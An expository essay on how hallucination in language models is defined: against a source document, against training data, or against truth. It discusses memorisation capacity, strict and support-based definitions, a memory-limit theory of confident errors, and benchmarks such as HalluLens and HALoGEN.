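# Defining hallucination in language models by reference to training data and grounding

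## How hallucination came to be defined against training data

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A hallucination is an output that reads fluently but lacks proper support. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Some check the output against a document that the user supplied, some against the facts of the world, and some against the training data, meaning all the text to which developers fitted the model. The training-data standard is awkward because people use language models largely to get sentences and answers that nobody has written down before, which the training data therefore cannot contain. Whether the data can still support such an output depends on how models learn from text and on what counts as support.

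### How a model learns from text

Developers start with a model whose weights, or parameters, are a large set of roughly random numbers. They feed it text in small units called tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and have it predict each next token. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap almost at random. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

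The finished model gives a probability to every possible next token. In the example, "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. The software picks among the likely tokens partly by chance, adds its pick to the text and predicts again, so the same question can get different answers. Developers follow pretraining, the first stage of training, with further stages. The training data includes everything used in these stages, which for OpenAI means ordinary web text, text from human trainers and synthetic examples that its own models generate.

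OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model in pretraining receives only examples of fluent language, with nothing to mark a sentence as true or false. Spelling and bracket matching follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. The paper contrasts these with the task of learning pets' birthdays from their photographs. A program will always make mistakes at this, however advanced it is, because nothing in a photograph of a dog predicts the date. The result of a sum is a systematic fact because it follows from a rule a model can learn, whereas a stranger's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can get it reliably only from text that states it.

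### What the weights keep

The weights are far too small to hold the training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) take as typical a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. They estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, the model could hold roughly one bit for every 500 tokens it was trained on. This figure is rough because the estimate comes from much smaller models, but no plausible correction would make room for a full copy.

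OpenAI's help page goes further and states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. This is too strong as a general description of language models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. From the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the team got it to produce nearly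 the whole novel.

That result concerns Meta's model, not ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) acknowledges the same behavior on a smaller scale. It describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases" but concedes that they occasionally repeat text, more often when the text appears many times in the training data.

Even when a model's weights hold a passage or a fact, nobody can look it up, because the weights have no index. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that the only way to map what a model has learned is to question it and check the answers by hand. The training data can be searched if the developer has kept them. A definition of hallucination has to make clear whether it refers to the training data or the weights, because a fact may be in the data and yet have left no usable trace in the weights.

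### Memorising and generalising

Morris and colleagues argue that a model can output something correctly without having memorised it. For example, a model asked to add two numbers can give the right answer without ever having seen that sum. Generalising, in this sense, means giving correct outputs for cases that were not in the training data. It is difficult to tell memorisation from generalisation when the case was in the data. If the training text includes the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer, a model that later answers correctly may be reciting the answer or calculating it.

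Their solution is to measure memorisation by compression. Let H(x | θ) be the length in bits of the shortest description of a text x for someone who already has a reference model θ, which stands for general knowledge of how such texts arise. Let θ̂ be the model under study. The amount of x that θ̂ has memorised is then

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

which is the number of bits that θ̂ saves over and above what general knowledge saves already. If the reference model can do arithmetic, the answer to 2^100 needs almost no description in the first place, θ̂ can save almost nothing, and the item barely counts as memorised. A random string of digits is the opposite case: general knowledge is no help with it, so every bit saved is memory. In practice the exact quantity is uncomputable, and Morris and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities that the two models give to the text.

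They first trained models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise from, and found that memorisation rose with the amount of data until it reached the 3.6-bit ceiling. With real text, the models also memorised until they were full. As the data grew further, they memorised less of individual samples and learned general patterns instead. So a model trained on far more text than it can hold, as modern ones are, must get much of its ability from patterns. For any definition of hallucination that appeals to training data, this means that whether an output matches the data does not show whether the model recalled it, derived it from patterns or made it up.

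### Definitions built on a source document

The word "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision, where it was once a favorable term for filling in detail that a blurred image lacked. In machine translation it came to mean a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". A translation with no connection to its source text is a failure even if what it says is true.

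Research on summarisation produced a more exact definition. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the input document does not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London does not give the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which counts as a hallucination although the year was correct.

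Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four 2020 systems and by the articles' own journalists. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained at least one hallucination, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which included background that the rest of the article left out. The hallucination rate was therefore clearly not a measure of error, and Maynez and colleagues did not treat it as one. They thought hallucinations were acceptable if they were factual and improved the summary. Few of the systems' additions met that condition. When annotators checked them against outside sources, more than 90% were wrong.

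Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, as when a system turned Sadiq Khan, whom the article mentions as a likely rival candidate, into a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material the document does not contain, such as "2016". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined the two types in the wording that most later writers use. Under its definitions, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor contradicted from it. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article on Covid-19 vaccines does not mention China and the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials, the addition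 is extrinsic, and it may well be true. The two sets of definitions can classify the same error differently. The article on the London election neither confirms nor rules out that Khan had once been mayor, so that error would be extrinsic under the 2022 definitions.

Both versions compare the output with the input and make no reference to training data. Other researchers had shown that a language model can be made to reproduce private details from its training text, such as phone numbers. Ji and colleagues class this as a form of hallucination because the details are not in the source the user provided. That classification now looks odd, because under a definition based on training data the same output would clearly not be a hallucination.

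### Two senses of grounding

Many writers say "grounded" where Maynez and colleagues say "supported". This use is easy to confuse with an older one from cognitive science. Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how symbols come to mean anything to the system that uses them. Someone who knows no Chinese could look up word after word in a Chinese-only dictionary and never learn what any of them refers to. Harnad answered that some words must connect directly to the world, through the ability to recognise the things they name, and that other words, including abstract ones, get their meaning from those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

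The evidential sense of grounding concerns claims rather than the meanings of words. A railway timetable is good evidence that a train leaves at nine, even though it can't understand words. A person who knows what "train" and "nine" mean can still state a departure time without evidence. A language model might therefore lack grounding in Harnad's sense and still make claims backed by excellent evidence. From here on, a claim is grounded to the extent that something in the training data or the user's input supports it.

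### When there is no source document

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't supply a document, so the definitions of hallucination from translation and summarisation, which depend on a source text, can't be applied. Maynez and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2020, when they remarked in passing that open-ended writing "requires the model to hallucinate text". Anyone who still wanted to use "hallucination" to mean a fault had to define it against something other than a source text.

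Researchers often replaced the source document with another reference without saying so. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, repeat the division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations and define it by a source document, but illustrate it with a user who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Their intrinsic hallucination is the answer "Charles Dickens", and their extrinsic one names the right author but adds that the manuscript was finished in 1797. The example has no source document, so the answers are compared with a "ground truth" instead. Ji and colleagues had already observed that work on question answering tended to treat world knowledge as the source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, blame the ambiguity of "source" for much of the confusion and use the training data and the user's input as the reference instead.

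Even when a model is given a document, whether its answer counts as a hallucination can depend on what the answer is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

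When the model has no source document, the two replacements can give opposite results. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its training data run to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, which warns that models may not know of later events. On 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). Suppose a user asks the model in August, "Who is Britain's prime minister?" If the model can search the web, a news report becomes its source and the older definitions work again. If it cannot, it might answer "Keir Starmer", which its training data support but which is no longer true. It might also guess "Andy Burnham" and be right, although no text from before the cutoff could have reported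 it.

There are four main views of the answers "Starmer" and "Burnham". The strict definition counts any claim that does not appear in the training data as a hallucination, even if it is true, so "Burnham" is a hallucination and "Starmer" is not. The support definition classifies both names the same way, but also allows claims that follow from the data by an accepted inference. For example, it allows the claim that Starmer is older than a particular village mayor if the data include both birth dates, even if no text compares them. The falsehood definition counts false claims as hallucinations, so "Starmer" is a hallucination and "Burnham" is not. OpenAI uses this definition when it describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". On the fourth view, the model produces either name by the same process of extending patterns from its training text, and people label the result "generalisation"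 or "hallucination" after checking it.

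## The view that anything absent from the training data is hallucinated

Let O be the set of all claims that appear in a model's training data. Under the strict definition, a claim in the model's output is a hallucination exactly when it is not in O. O contains claims rather than strings of words, so a model that rewords a sentence from its training data is not hallucinating under this definition.

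This test does not depend on whether a claim is true, which is why the correct answer "Burnham" counted as a hallucination in the example of the British prime minister. If a website in the training data repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that repeats it too has not hallucinated. The strict definition also has no category for claims that nobody can check, since every claim is either in O or a hallucination. Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination as disagreement with a chosen reference, recommend marking such claims as unknown.

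### Spurious memories in early neural networks

The idea is older than language models. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, studied networks of 30 to 1,000 artificial neurons, each either on or off. To store a pattern, they raised the connection strength between neurons that the pattern put in the same state and lowered it between neurons that the pattern put in different states. A network started from part of a stored pattern usually settled into the whole pattern, but it could also settle into stable patterns that nobody had stored, which they called spurious memories.

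Hopfield and colleagues illustrated this with a network that has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", and may then also produce "Walter, grey". In their model, black and white are opposite patterns, so the connections that tie Walter to each of them cancel out. Grey resembles both equally, so nothing prevents the network from pairing it with Walter. They called such associations illogical but perhaps "plausible", because they arise from correlations among the real memories.

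Some later writers on neural networks used "confabulation" for a stable pattern that matches nothing the network has learned. This is the strict definition applied to patterns instead of claims, so a pattern the network hasn't learned counts as a confabulation even if it happens to be accurate. The word has since become an alternative to "hallucination" as a name for chatbot errors, but there it usually means a plausible falsehood.

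Hopfield and colleagues regarded spurious memories as a fault and found a way to make them rarer. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) takes a more favourable view of them in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Spurious patterns formed when the training images exceeded a model's memory capacity, and the paper interprets them as an early sign that the model is generalising. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that these patterns cause the generalisation. Whether an unstored pattern is a defect depends on the purpose of the network. It is a failure in a network meant to recall stored patterns, but people use image generators to make new pictures.

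### A strict definition for language models

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) clearly states the strict view. Its experiments suggest that differential privacy, a way of training a model that limits how much any single example can influence it, increases hallucination. An appendix defines hallucination as the production of any claim "not supported" by what the model was trained on. The paper applies this definition strictly, counting a correct fact as a hallucination if it is not grounded in the data and accepting a correct claim if it "appears somewhere in the training data". The word "supported" could also cover inference, which would make this the support definition, but the paper does not mention claims that follow from the data without appearing there.

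Ramesh and colleagues also apply the definition to each stage of training separately. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its developers then fine-tuned it on medical articles that never mention Australia. If the model names Canberra as the capital, it has committed a "finetuning hallucination" but not a pretraining one. The label seems perverse for a correct answer, but the researchers wanted to measure what a model had learned from a particular set of new texts, and answers it knew from elsewhere would distort that measurement. The example also shows that O is not well defined until someone specifies which stages of training it covers.

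The appendix seems to conflict with the paper's first footnote, which describes hallucination as the generation of "false information" and then, unless stated otherwise, restricts it to information that the training data do not support. Read literally, the footnote requires a hallucination to be both false and unsupported, which would exclude the correct but ungrounded facts that the appendix includes. Another footnote counts accurate content as hallucination if the data contradict or fail to support it, on the ground that the training dataset is the only "source of truth". If so, "false" simply means "not supported by the data", and the two definitions agree. But the appendix calls some ungrounded facts "correct", which makes sense only if there is another standard of truth outside the data. The definitions are therefore consistent only if "false" refers to the data and "correct" refers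 to the world. The appendix is the better guide to what the researchers meant, because it explicitly addresses the disputed case and the first footnote refers readers to it for the definition.

Researchers who work with images have a similar rule, with the picture in place of the training data. The annotator instructions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) give the example of a model that describes a photograph of a generic tropical beach as "a beach in Thailand". Annotators should mark this as a hallucination, even though the beach may well be in Thailand. If the model says only that the beach "might be" in Thailand, they should still judge whether the picture supports the underlying claim.

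### Arguments for the strict definition

One advantage of the strict definition is that people can apply it without finding out what is true. To check a claim about a stranger's birthday, they need only the training data, whereas the falsehood definition requires them to find out the birthday. The strict definition's classifications also stay the same when the world changes. The answer "Keir Starmer" became false on 20 July 2026 without any change in the model, but its classification under the strict definition stayed the same.

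Another advantage is that a developer who has kept the training data can check where a claim might have come from. If a model recommends a dose of a medicine, a reviewer can look for a passage that gives the dose and judge how reliable it is. One matching passage proves that the claim is in the training data, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the claim is absent, because it may have missed the same claim in other words. A match also does not prove that the model's answer came from that passage.

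The best argument for the strict definition concerns lucky guesses. Suppose the training data mention a woman without giving her date of birth, and a model asked for her birthday answers "3 March". The answer has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model answers the same question about 365 such people, it will be right about once. Under the falsehood definition, the other 364 answers are hallucinations and the correct one is not. Yet the model arrived at the correct answer in the same way as the others, and the user has no more reason to trust it. The strict definition counts all 365 answers as hallucinations, which seems the better description.

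Even researchers who reject the strict definition sometimes accept this reasoning. The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) allow correct details that go beyond the reference answer, but they count any confident and specific answer as a hallucination when the reference answer is "Unknown".

The argument is a good reason to reject the falsehood definition, but a weaker reason to adopt the strict one. The support definition also treats the lucky birthday as a hallucination, since no accepted inference leads to the date. The argument also works only because birthdays are arbitrary. With a systematic fact such as a sum, a model doesn't need luck to give an answer that no text contains. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) describes a system that has been told that 1+1=2 and that x*2=x+x. Nobody would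 want it to answer "I don't know" when asked for 1*2, but a program that could only look up stored records would have to.

The strict definition can also misjudge the cases that motivate it. Suppose the woman's birthday appeared once in the training data but left no usable trace in the weights. The model would still be guessing, and 3 March would still be right only by luck, but the strict definition would not count the claim as a hallucination because it is in O. A lucky guess is faulty because of how the model reached it. Absence from the training data is not the same as guessing, though it is good evidence of guessing when the fact is arbitrary.

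### A closed world of arbitrary facts

At least for arbitrary facts, it is clear that a model satisfying the strict definition would accept the facts in its training data and reject everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how much memory this would take.

They begin from the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever is not recorded counts as false. People use it when they conclude that there is no train at 9:15 because the railway timetable doesn't list one. (Xu uses "closed world" to mean a world in which future cases resemble the training data, and warns readers not to confuse the two.) If the training data contain no errors, the strict definition and the falsehood definition agree under the closed-world assumption, because everything outside O is false by convention.

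Guo and Li adopt this view as a simplification that removes one familiar source of error, not as an account of truth or a definition of hallucination. In the real world, someone may ask a model for a birthday that was not in its training data, and any date it gives will be a guess. In a closed world, a model that recognises the facts it was trained on can safely reject all other claims, so it has no need to guess. Any hallucinations that remain must therefore have another cause, which Guo and Li identify as limited memory.

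One account describes the model's task as membership testing. Let U be a large set of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date, and let K be the n claims in U that are facts. Training leaves some information about K in the model's weights. When asked about a claim, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be in K. A hallucination is a high score for a claim that is not in K.

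The memory that the model needs depends on how differently it scores facts and non-facts. Let μ_K be the distribution of its scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of its scores on non-facts. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the least memory that can achieve a given level of error is about

n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits,

where μ_K and μ_N are whichever distributions meet the error limits at the lowest cost. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over a list of possible scores x, it is the sum of P(x) × log2(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero if the model scores facts and non-facts alike, which takes no memory at all, and it grows as the model separates them more sharply.

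The simplest case is a one-sided filter, which gives a score of 1 to every fact and to a fraction e of the non-facts, and 0 to all other non-facts. Since facts always score 1, the sum has only one term, and the filter needs log2(1/e) bits per fact. A false-positive rate of 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 10. Each further bit per fact halves the rate, so it never reaches zero. Letting the model forget some of the facts would not help either. Guo and Li show that, as the set of plausible claims grows without limit, a model with finite memory can avoid false positives altogether only by rejecting everything.

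A model's weights must hold grammar, arithmetic and everything else it has learned, as well as arbitrary facts. If they held only facts, a model with 8 billion parameters would have room for over 4 billion of them at a 1% error rate, assuming that each parameter could store 3.6 bits, the ceiling that Morris and colleagues estimated. Guo and Li argue that training gives priority to regularities such as grammar and arithmetic, because they improve predictions across far more text than any single birthday does. Arbitrary facts get the space that is left. A small error rate can also mean many errors. If there are a billion plausible non-facts, a model that accepts 0.1% of them accepts a million.

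### Why limited memory leads to confident errors

Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training loss, the best strategy for a model with limited memory is to give every fact the same high score, give exactly that score to a fraction q of the non-facts, and give zero to the rest. The loss is −ln x when a fact gets the score x and −ln(1−x) when a non-fact does. With b bits of memory per fact, q is 2^(−b). The model does worse if it forgets some facts or is unsure about all of them.

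Suppose a model has 2 bits of memory per fact. The memory works like a test that all facts pass and most non-facts fail. Two bits are enough to exclude three quarters of the non-facts, which the model can safely score zero. It cannot distinguish the remaining quarter from facts, so it must give them the same score. If training presents facts and non-facts equally often, then out of 100 of each, 100 facts and 25 non-facts pass. Facts make up 80% of the claims that pass, so the score with the lowest loss is 0.8. The model is then 80% confident in every fact and in a quarter of all non-facts.

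The alternative is to forget half the facts and use the same memory to recognise the other half more reliably. This would accept fewer than 2% of non-facts as facts. But the forgotten facts would share an intermediate score with nearly all the non-facts, and the average combined loss on a fact and a non-fact would be about 1.02, compared with 0.63 for the strategy that hallucinates.

The errors are hard to filter out because the accepted non-facts have the same confidence score as the facts, so any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts them. If a model does not follow the optimal strategy, a threshold may partly separate its scores, but no threshold can reduce its error rates below the limit set by its memory. Making the model more cautious reduces hallucinations only by making it reject more facts. Guo and Li note that this limit does not apply to a model with access to an external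 store of documents, because it no longer has to keep the facts in its weights.

### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the theory on small language models that they trained from scratch. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the non-facts were other random strings of the same length, so nothing about a string shows which group it belongs to. An exact record of the list would take about 58 bits per string. The networks had only 0.6 to 2.2 parameters per string and stored roughly 2 bits in each parameter, so they could not have remembered the list perfectly.

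As the theory predicts, some non-facts received the same high scores as facts. But when Guo and Li gave errors on facts little weight in training, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at two points as predicted. Still, the distributions corresponded to only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. Giving more weight to errors on facts made the networks recognise more facts but also sharply increased hallucinations.

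The second set of tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li left its original weights unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones on 10,000 facts. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit numbers, and in others ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue. To make non-facts that looked like ISBNs, they took the first four digits of a real one, chose the next eight at random and calculated the correct final check digit. All 12 runs came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error, even for ISBNs, which the model might already have known something about.

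These experiments are good evidence for the theory in the setting it describes, but that setting differs from ordinary use. The models scored claims supplied to them and were trained on examples labelled as non-facts, whereas a chatbot composes its own claims and sees no such labels in pretraining. Guo and Li point to work by Pan and colleagues that comes closer to ordinary use. After training on 400,000 invented personal profiles, a model with 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in the data. A model with 7 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. The models produced fluent profiles with false details instead of giving no answer.

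The ISBN test also shows the closed-world assumption in practice. Guo and Li removed from the non-facts any number that was among their 10,000 facts, but not the numbers of other real books. Some "non-facts" may therefore be genuine ISBNs by chance, and the experiment would count a model as wrong for correctly accepting one. This scoring is correct for a test of memory, since the model had no better reason to accept that number than an invented one, but a librarian checking whether the book exists would count the answer as right.

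## The view that output must be consistent with the training data

Bang and colleagues, who created a set of hallucination tests called HalluLens, require a model's output to be consistent with the material the model has had access to, but they do not require every claim to appear in the training data. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the user's input. They treat whether the output is true as a separate question, which they call factuality.

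The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summarisation, but their meaning has shifted. Bang and colleagues classify a hallucination as intrinsic if the input does not support it. If a model adds the correct year of London's mayoral election, 2016, to a summary, and the year is in its training data but not in the input, they would class the addition as intrinsic, whereas Maynez and colleagues called it extrinsic.

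### Why they separate hallucination from factuality

With this approach, as with the strict definition, an evaluator doesn't have to find out what is true. Bang and colleagues value this because an outside authority on the facts may be disputed or go out of date. They found examples in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One question is where in Asia cannabis is legal, and the official answer is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand then decriminalised cannabis for a time, which made that answer wrong.

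Bang and colleagues' main example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names the Tokyo Games of 2021. This answer was wrong by December 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. They call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, since it agrees with the training data. They also give a case in which a true answer is a hallucination. A document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris".

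Whether "Tokyo" is consistent with the training data depends on what "latest" means and whether the model can know the current date. The answer is consistent if "latest" means "latest as of September 2023", or if the model has no way of knowing the date. But if "latest" refers to the day on which the user asks, a model that knew the date could infer that Paris had probably replaced Tokyo, because news reports from before September 2023 had already announced that Paris would host the Games in the summer of 2024.

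### Two readings of "consistent"

In another example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model replies that the shop is known for its unusual collection of novels. They class this as an extrinsic hallucination because the shop is absent from the training data.

In the ordinary sense, two statements are consistent if they can both be true. Probably nothing in the training data contradicts the claim that Hong Kong has a bookstore called Storyhouse, so the invented description is consistent with the data in this sense. For the example to count as a hallucination, "consistent" must have a stricter meaning.

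On the weak reading, a claim is a hallucination if and only if the training data contradict it. On the strong reading, a claim is a hallucination unless it follows from what the training data state, which is the same as the support definition. As long as the training data do not contradict themselves, the two readings differ only on claims that the data neither imply nor rule out.

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) sorts outputs by these logical relations, using examples from systems that turn database records into sentences. Suppose a record describes a restaurant as Italian and low-priced. The table shows how each reading would classify four descriptions of the restaurant.

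| Relation to the record | Description | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from it | "an Italian restaurant" | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Implies it and adds to it | "an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Logically independent of it | "a vegetarian restaurant" | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Contradicts it | "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination | Hallucination |

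The older category of extrinsic hallucination covers both middle rows, because the record neither supports nor contradicts either description. Van Deemter objects that they are different errors. The second row's description reports the whole record and adds one detail, while the third row's also leaves out the cuisine and the price.

This distinction matters less when the reference is a model's training data, since no ordinary answer implies everything on the web. An answer either follows from the data, contradicts the data or does neither. "Tokyo" follows from the data if "latest" means as of the training cutoff. Bang and colleagues also imagine a model that names Cape Town as the latest host, which contradicts the data. Only the description of Storyhouse does neither, so the two readings differ only on that example.

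A contradiction can also depend on inference. For *HALoGEN*, another set of hallucination tests, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Probably no one has written that the two men never met. But Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844, so data that include both dates rule out a meeting. Even the weak reading therefore requires deciding which inferences are acceptable.

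### Which reading HalluLens needs

The Storyhouse example requires the strong reading, and so do the tests, which count any information about a nonexistent thing as a hallucination. When Bang and colleagues check long answers against Wikipedia, they also count claims they can neither confirm nor refute. Their definitions are less clear. They define extrinsic hallucination only as output "not consistent with" the training data, but their definition of intrinsic hallucination explicitly includes output that the input does not support.

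Later researchers have adopted the strong reading. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the HalluLens tests and describes extrinsic hallucinations as responses "unsupported by" knowledge that should have been in the model's pretraining data. This wording also slightly changes the standard for comparison, from the data a developer used to the data one would expect a developer to use. A claim on a Wikipedia page that the developer happened to leave out would count as supported.

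The weak reading also has defenders. Liu and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen reference. In their example, a model describes Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, using a document according to which Freedonia has no real capital. The model's claim that the capital is Freedstadt is a hallucination, but its claim that Freedonia has two million people is not, because the population is unknown according to the reference. Van Deemter describes a similar policy in a pilot study of computer-written advertisements. Annotators are encouraged to overlook phrases such as "amazing atmosphere" that have no support in the record, because they would be hard to prove false.

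This leniency is reasonable for advertising but not for factual questions. In the earlier example, the training data do not mention the woman's date of birth. They contradict none of the 365 dates a model might guess, so no guess is a hallucination on the weak reading, whereas even the falsehood definition counts 364 of them as hallucinations. The weak reading is therefore most lenient where the training data give a model the least information.

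Under the closed-world assumption, the data would contradict the existence of Storyhouse, so the weak and strong readings would agree. But the assumption is suitable only for records that are meant to be complete, and the web is not a complete register of Hong Kong's bookstores. The strong reading does not need the assumption, because it treats the shop's existence as unsupported without treating it as false.

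### When the training data contradict themselves

Van Deemter's classification assumes that the reference contains no contradictions. He notes in a footnote that this would rarely hold if the reference were all the data that shape a model's answer. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of a training set with both accurate news articles about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya.

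In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Training data that contradict themselves about Obama would therefore imply both that Storyhouse exists and that it does not. Nothing would be a hallucination on the strong reading, because every claim would follow from the data, and everything would be one on the weak reading, because the data would also contradict every claim. Van Deemter suggests using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but warns that this would considerably complicate the idea of one text following from another.

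Bang and colleagues avoid the problem by not counting a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. An evaluator then needs to find only one supporting passage and can ignore any that contradict the claim. They apply the same rule to controversial statements, which are acceptable if the data contain some evidence for them.

Under the rule, "Hawaii" and "Kenya" both pass, although they cannot both be right and their sources are far from equal. The weak reading is no better if an evaluator applies it one passage at a time, because each answer contradicts some passage, so both would count as hallucinations.

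The rule also does not specify how large a "part" is. Suppose one biography states that a singer was born in Leeds in 1950 and another that she was born in York in 1952. If a model answers "Leeds, in 1952", neither biography supports the combination. Bang and colleagues recognise that contradictory data can lead to output that matches no particular part of the data, and they would presumably call this answer a hallucination. But if an evaluator first splits the answer into single claims, as HalluLens does with long answers, it passes, because one biography supports "born in Leeds" and the other supports "born in 1952". To catch the error, the evaluator has to require one source to support the whole answer, which would also rule out legitimate answers that combine facts from several documents.

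### Myths and misread passages

Under the any-part rule, a model that repeats a popular myth is not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues accept this and argue that TruthfulQA measures factuality, not hallucination, because the errors it detects often come from human falsehoods that models learned from their training data. The first version of their paper, from April 2025, illustrated this exemption from counting as hallucination with answers that had become outdated. The version published that July extends the exemption to any "factually inaccurate" answer that is consistent with the training data.

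Under this rule, a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by adding false data to the training set. If a model invents a battle and the developer adds a web page about that battle to the next model's training data, the same answer from the next model no longer counts as a hallucination. The user is no better informed, and the error now has an apparent source.

The number of errors the exemption would cover depends heavily on the subject. Ravichander and colleagues define hallucination relative to established knowledge or the user's input, so they include errors learned from the training data. They also try to trace where errors came from. In Type A errors, the training data contained the correct fact. In Type B errors, it contained an incorrect fact or one that the model took out of context. In Type C errors, it contained neither. An error can be both Type A and Type B, as "Kenya"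 would be in the Obama example.

When the models described impossible historical meetings, the two people's names seldom appeared in the same document, so the exemption would excuse few of these errors. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the text that the researchers searched. The pattern was different for programming, where models sometimes write code that relies on packages missing from the official Python index. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 such package names appeared in a large collection of web text. Meta has not published that model's training data, so the collection was only a likely stand-in. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the figure was 28 of 73.

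Not all of these matches show that the data support the error. Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents and found that a name might belong to a file in somebody's project, a function inside another package or a program in a different language. OLMo's invented packages included "your_project_directory", which looks like a tutorial placeholder that readers are meant to replace. The training data contain the name but may not contain the claim that Python users can install a package with that name. Anyone applying the any-part rule fairly would therefore have to check what each passage means, and would still count many Type B errors as hallucinations.

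### Whether different remedies justify different names

Bang and colleagues defend their distinction on practical grounds. A model that has learned to decline when unsure will make things up less often, but it will not know more facts. Giving it access to current documents can correct outdated answers. They conclude that hallucination and factuality need separate tests so that developers can track progress on each.

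They are right that one remedy won't work for everything. If a myth appears thousands of times in the training data, a model may be as confident of it as of any fact, so training the model to decline when unsure would do little to stop it from repeating the myth. But the same remedy can help with more than one kind of error. A web search would have shown that Paris hosted the latest Olympics, and would have found no trace of Storyhouse. Bang and colleagues themselves used a search engine to confirm that their invented businesses did not exist.

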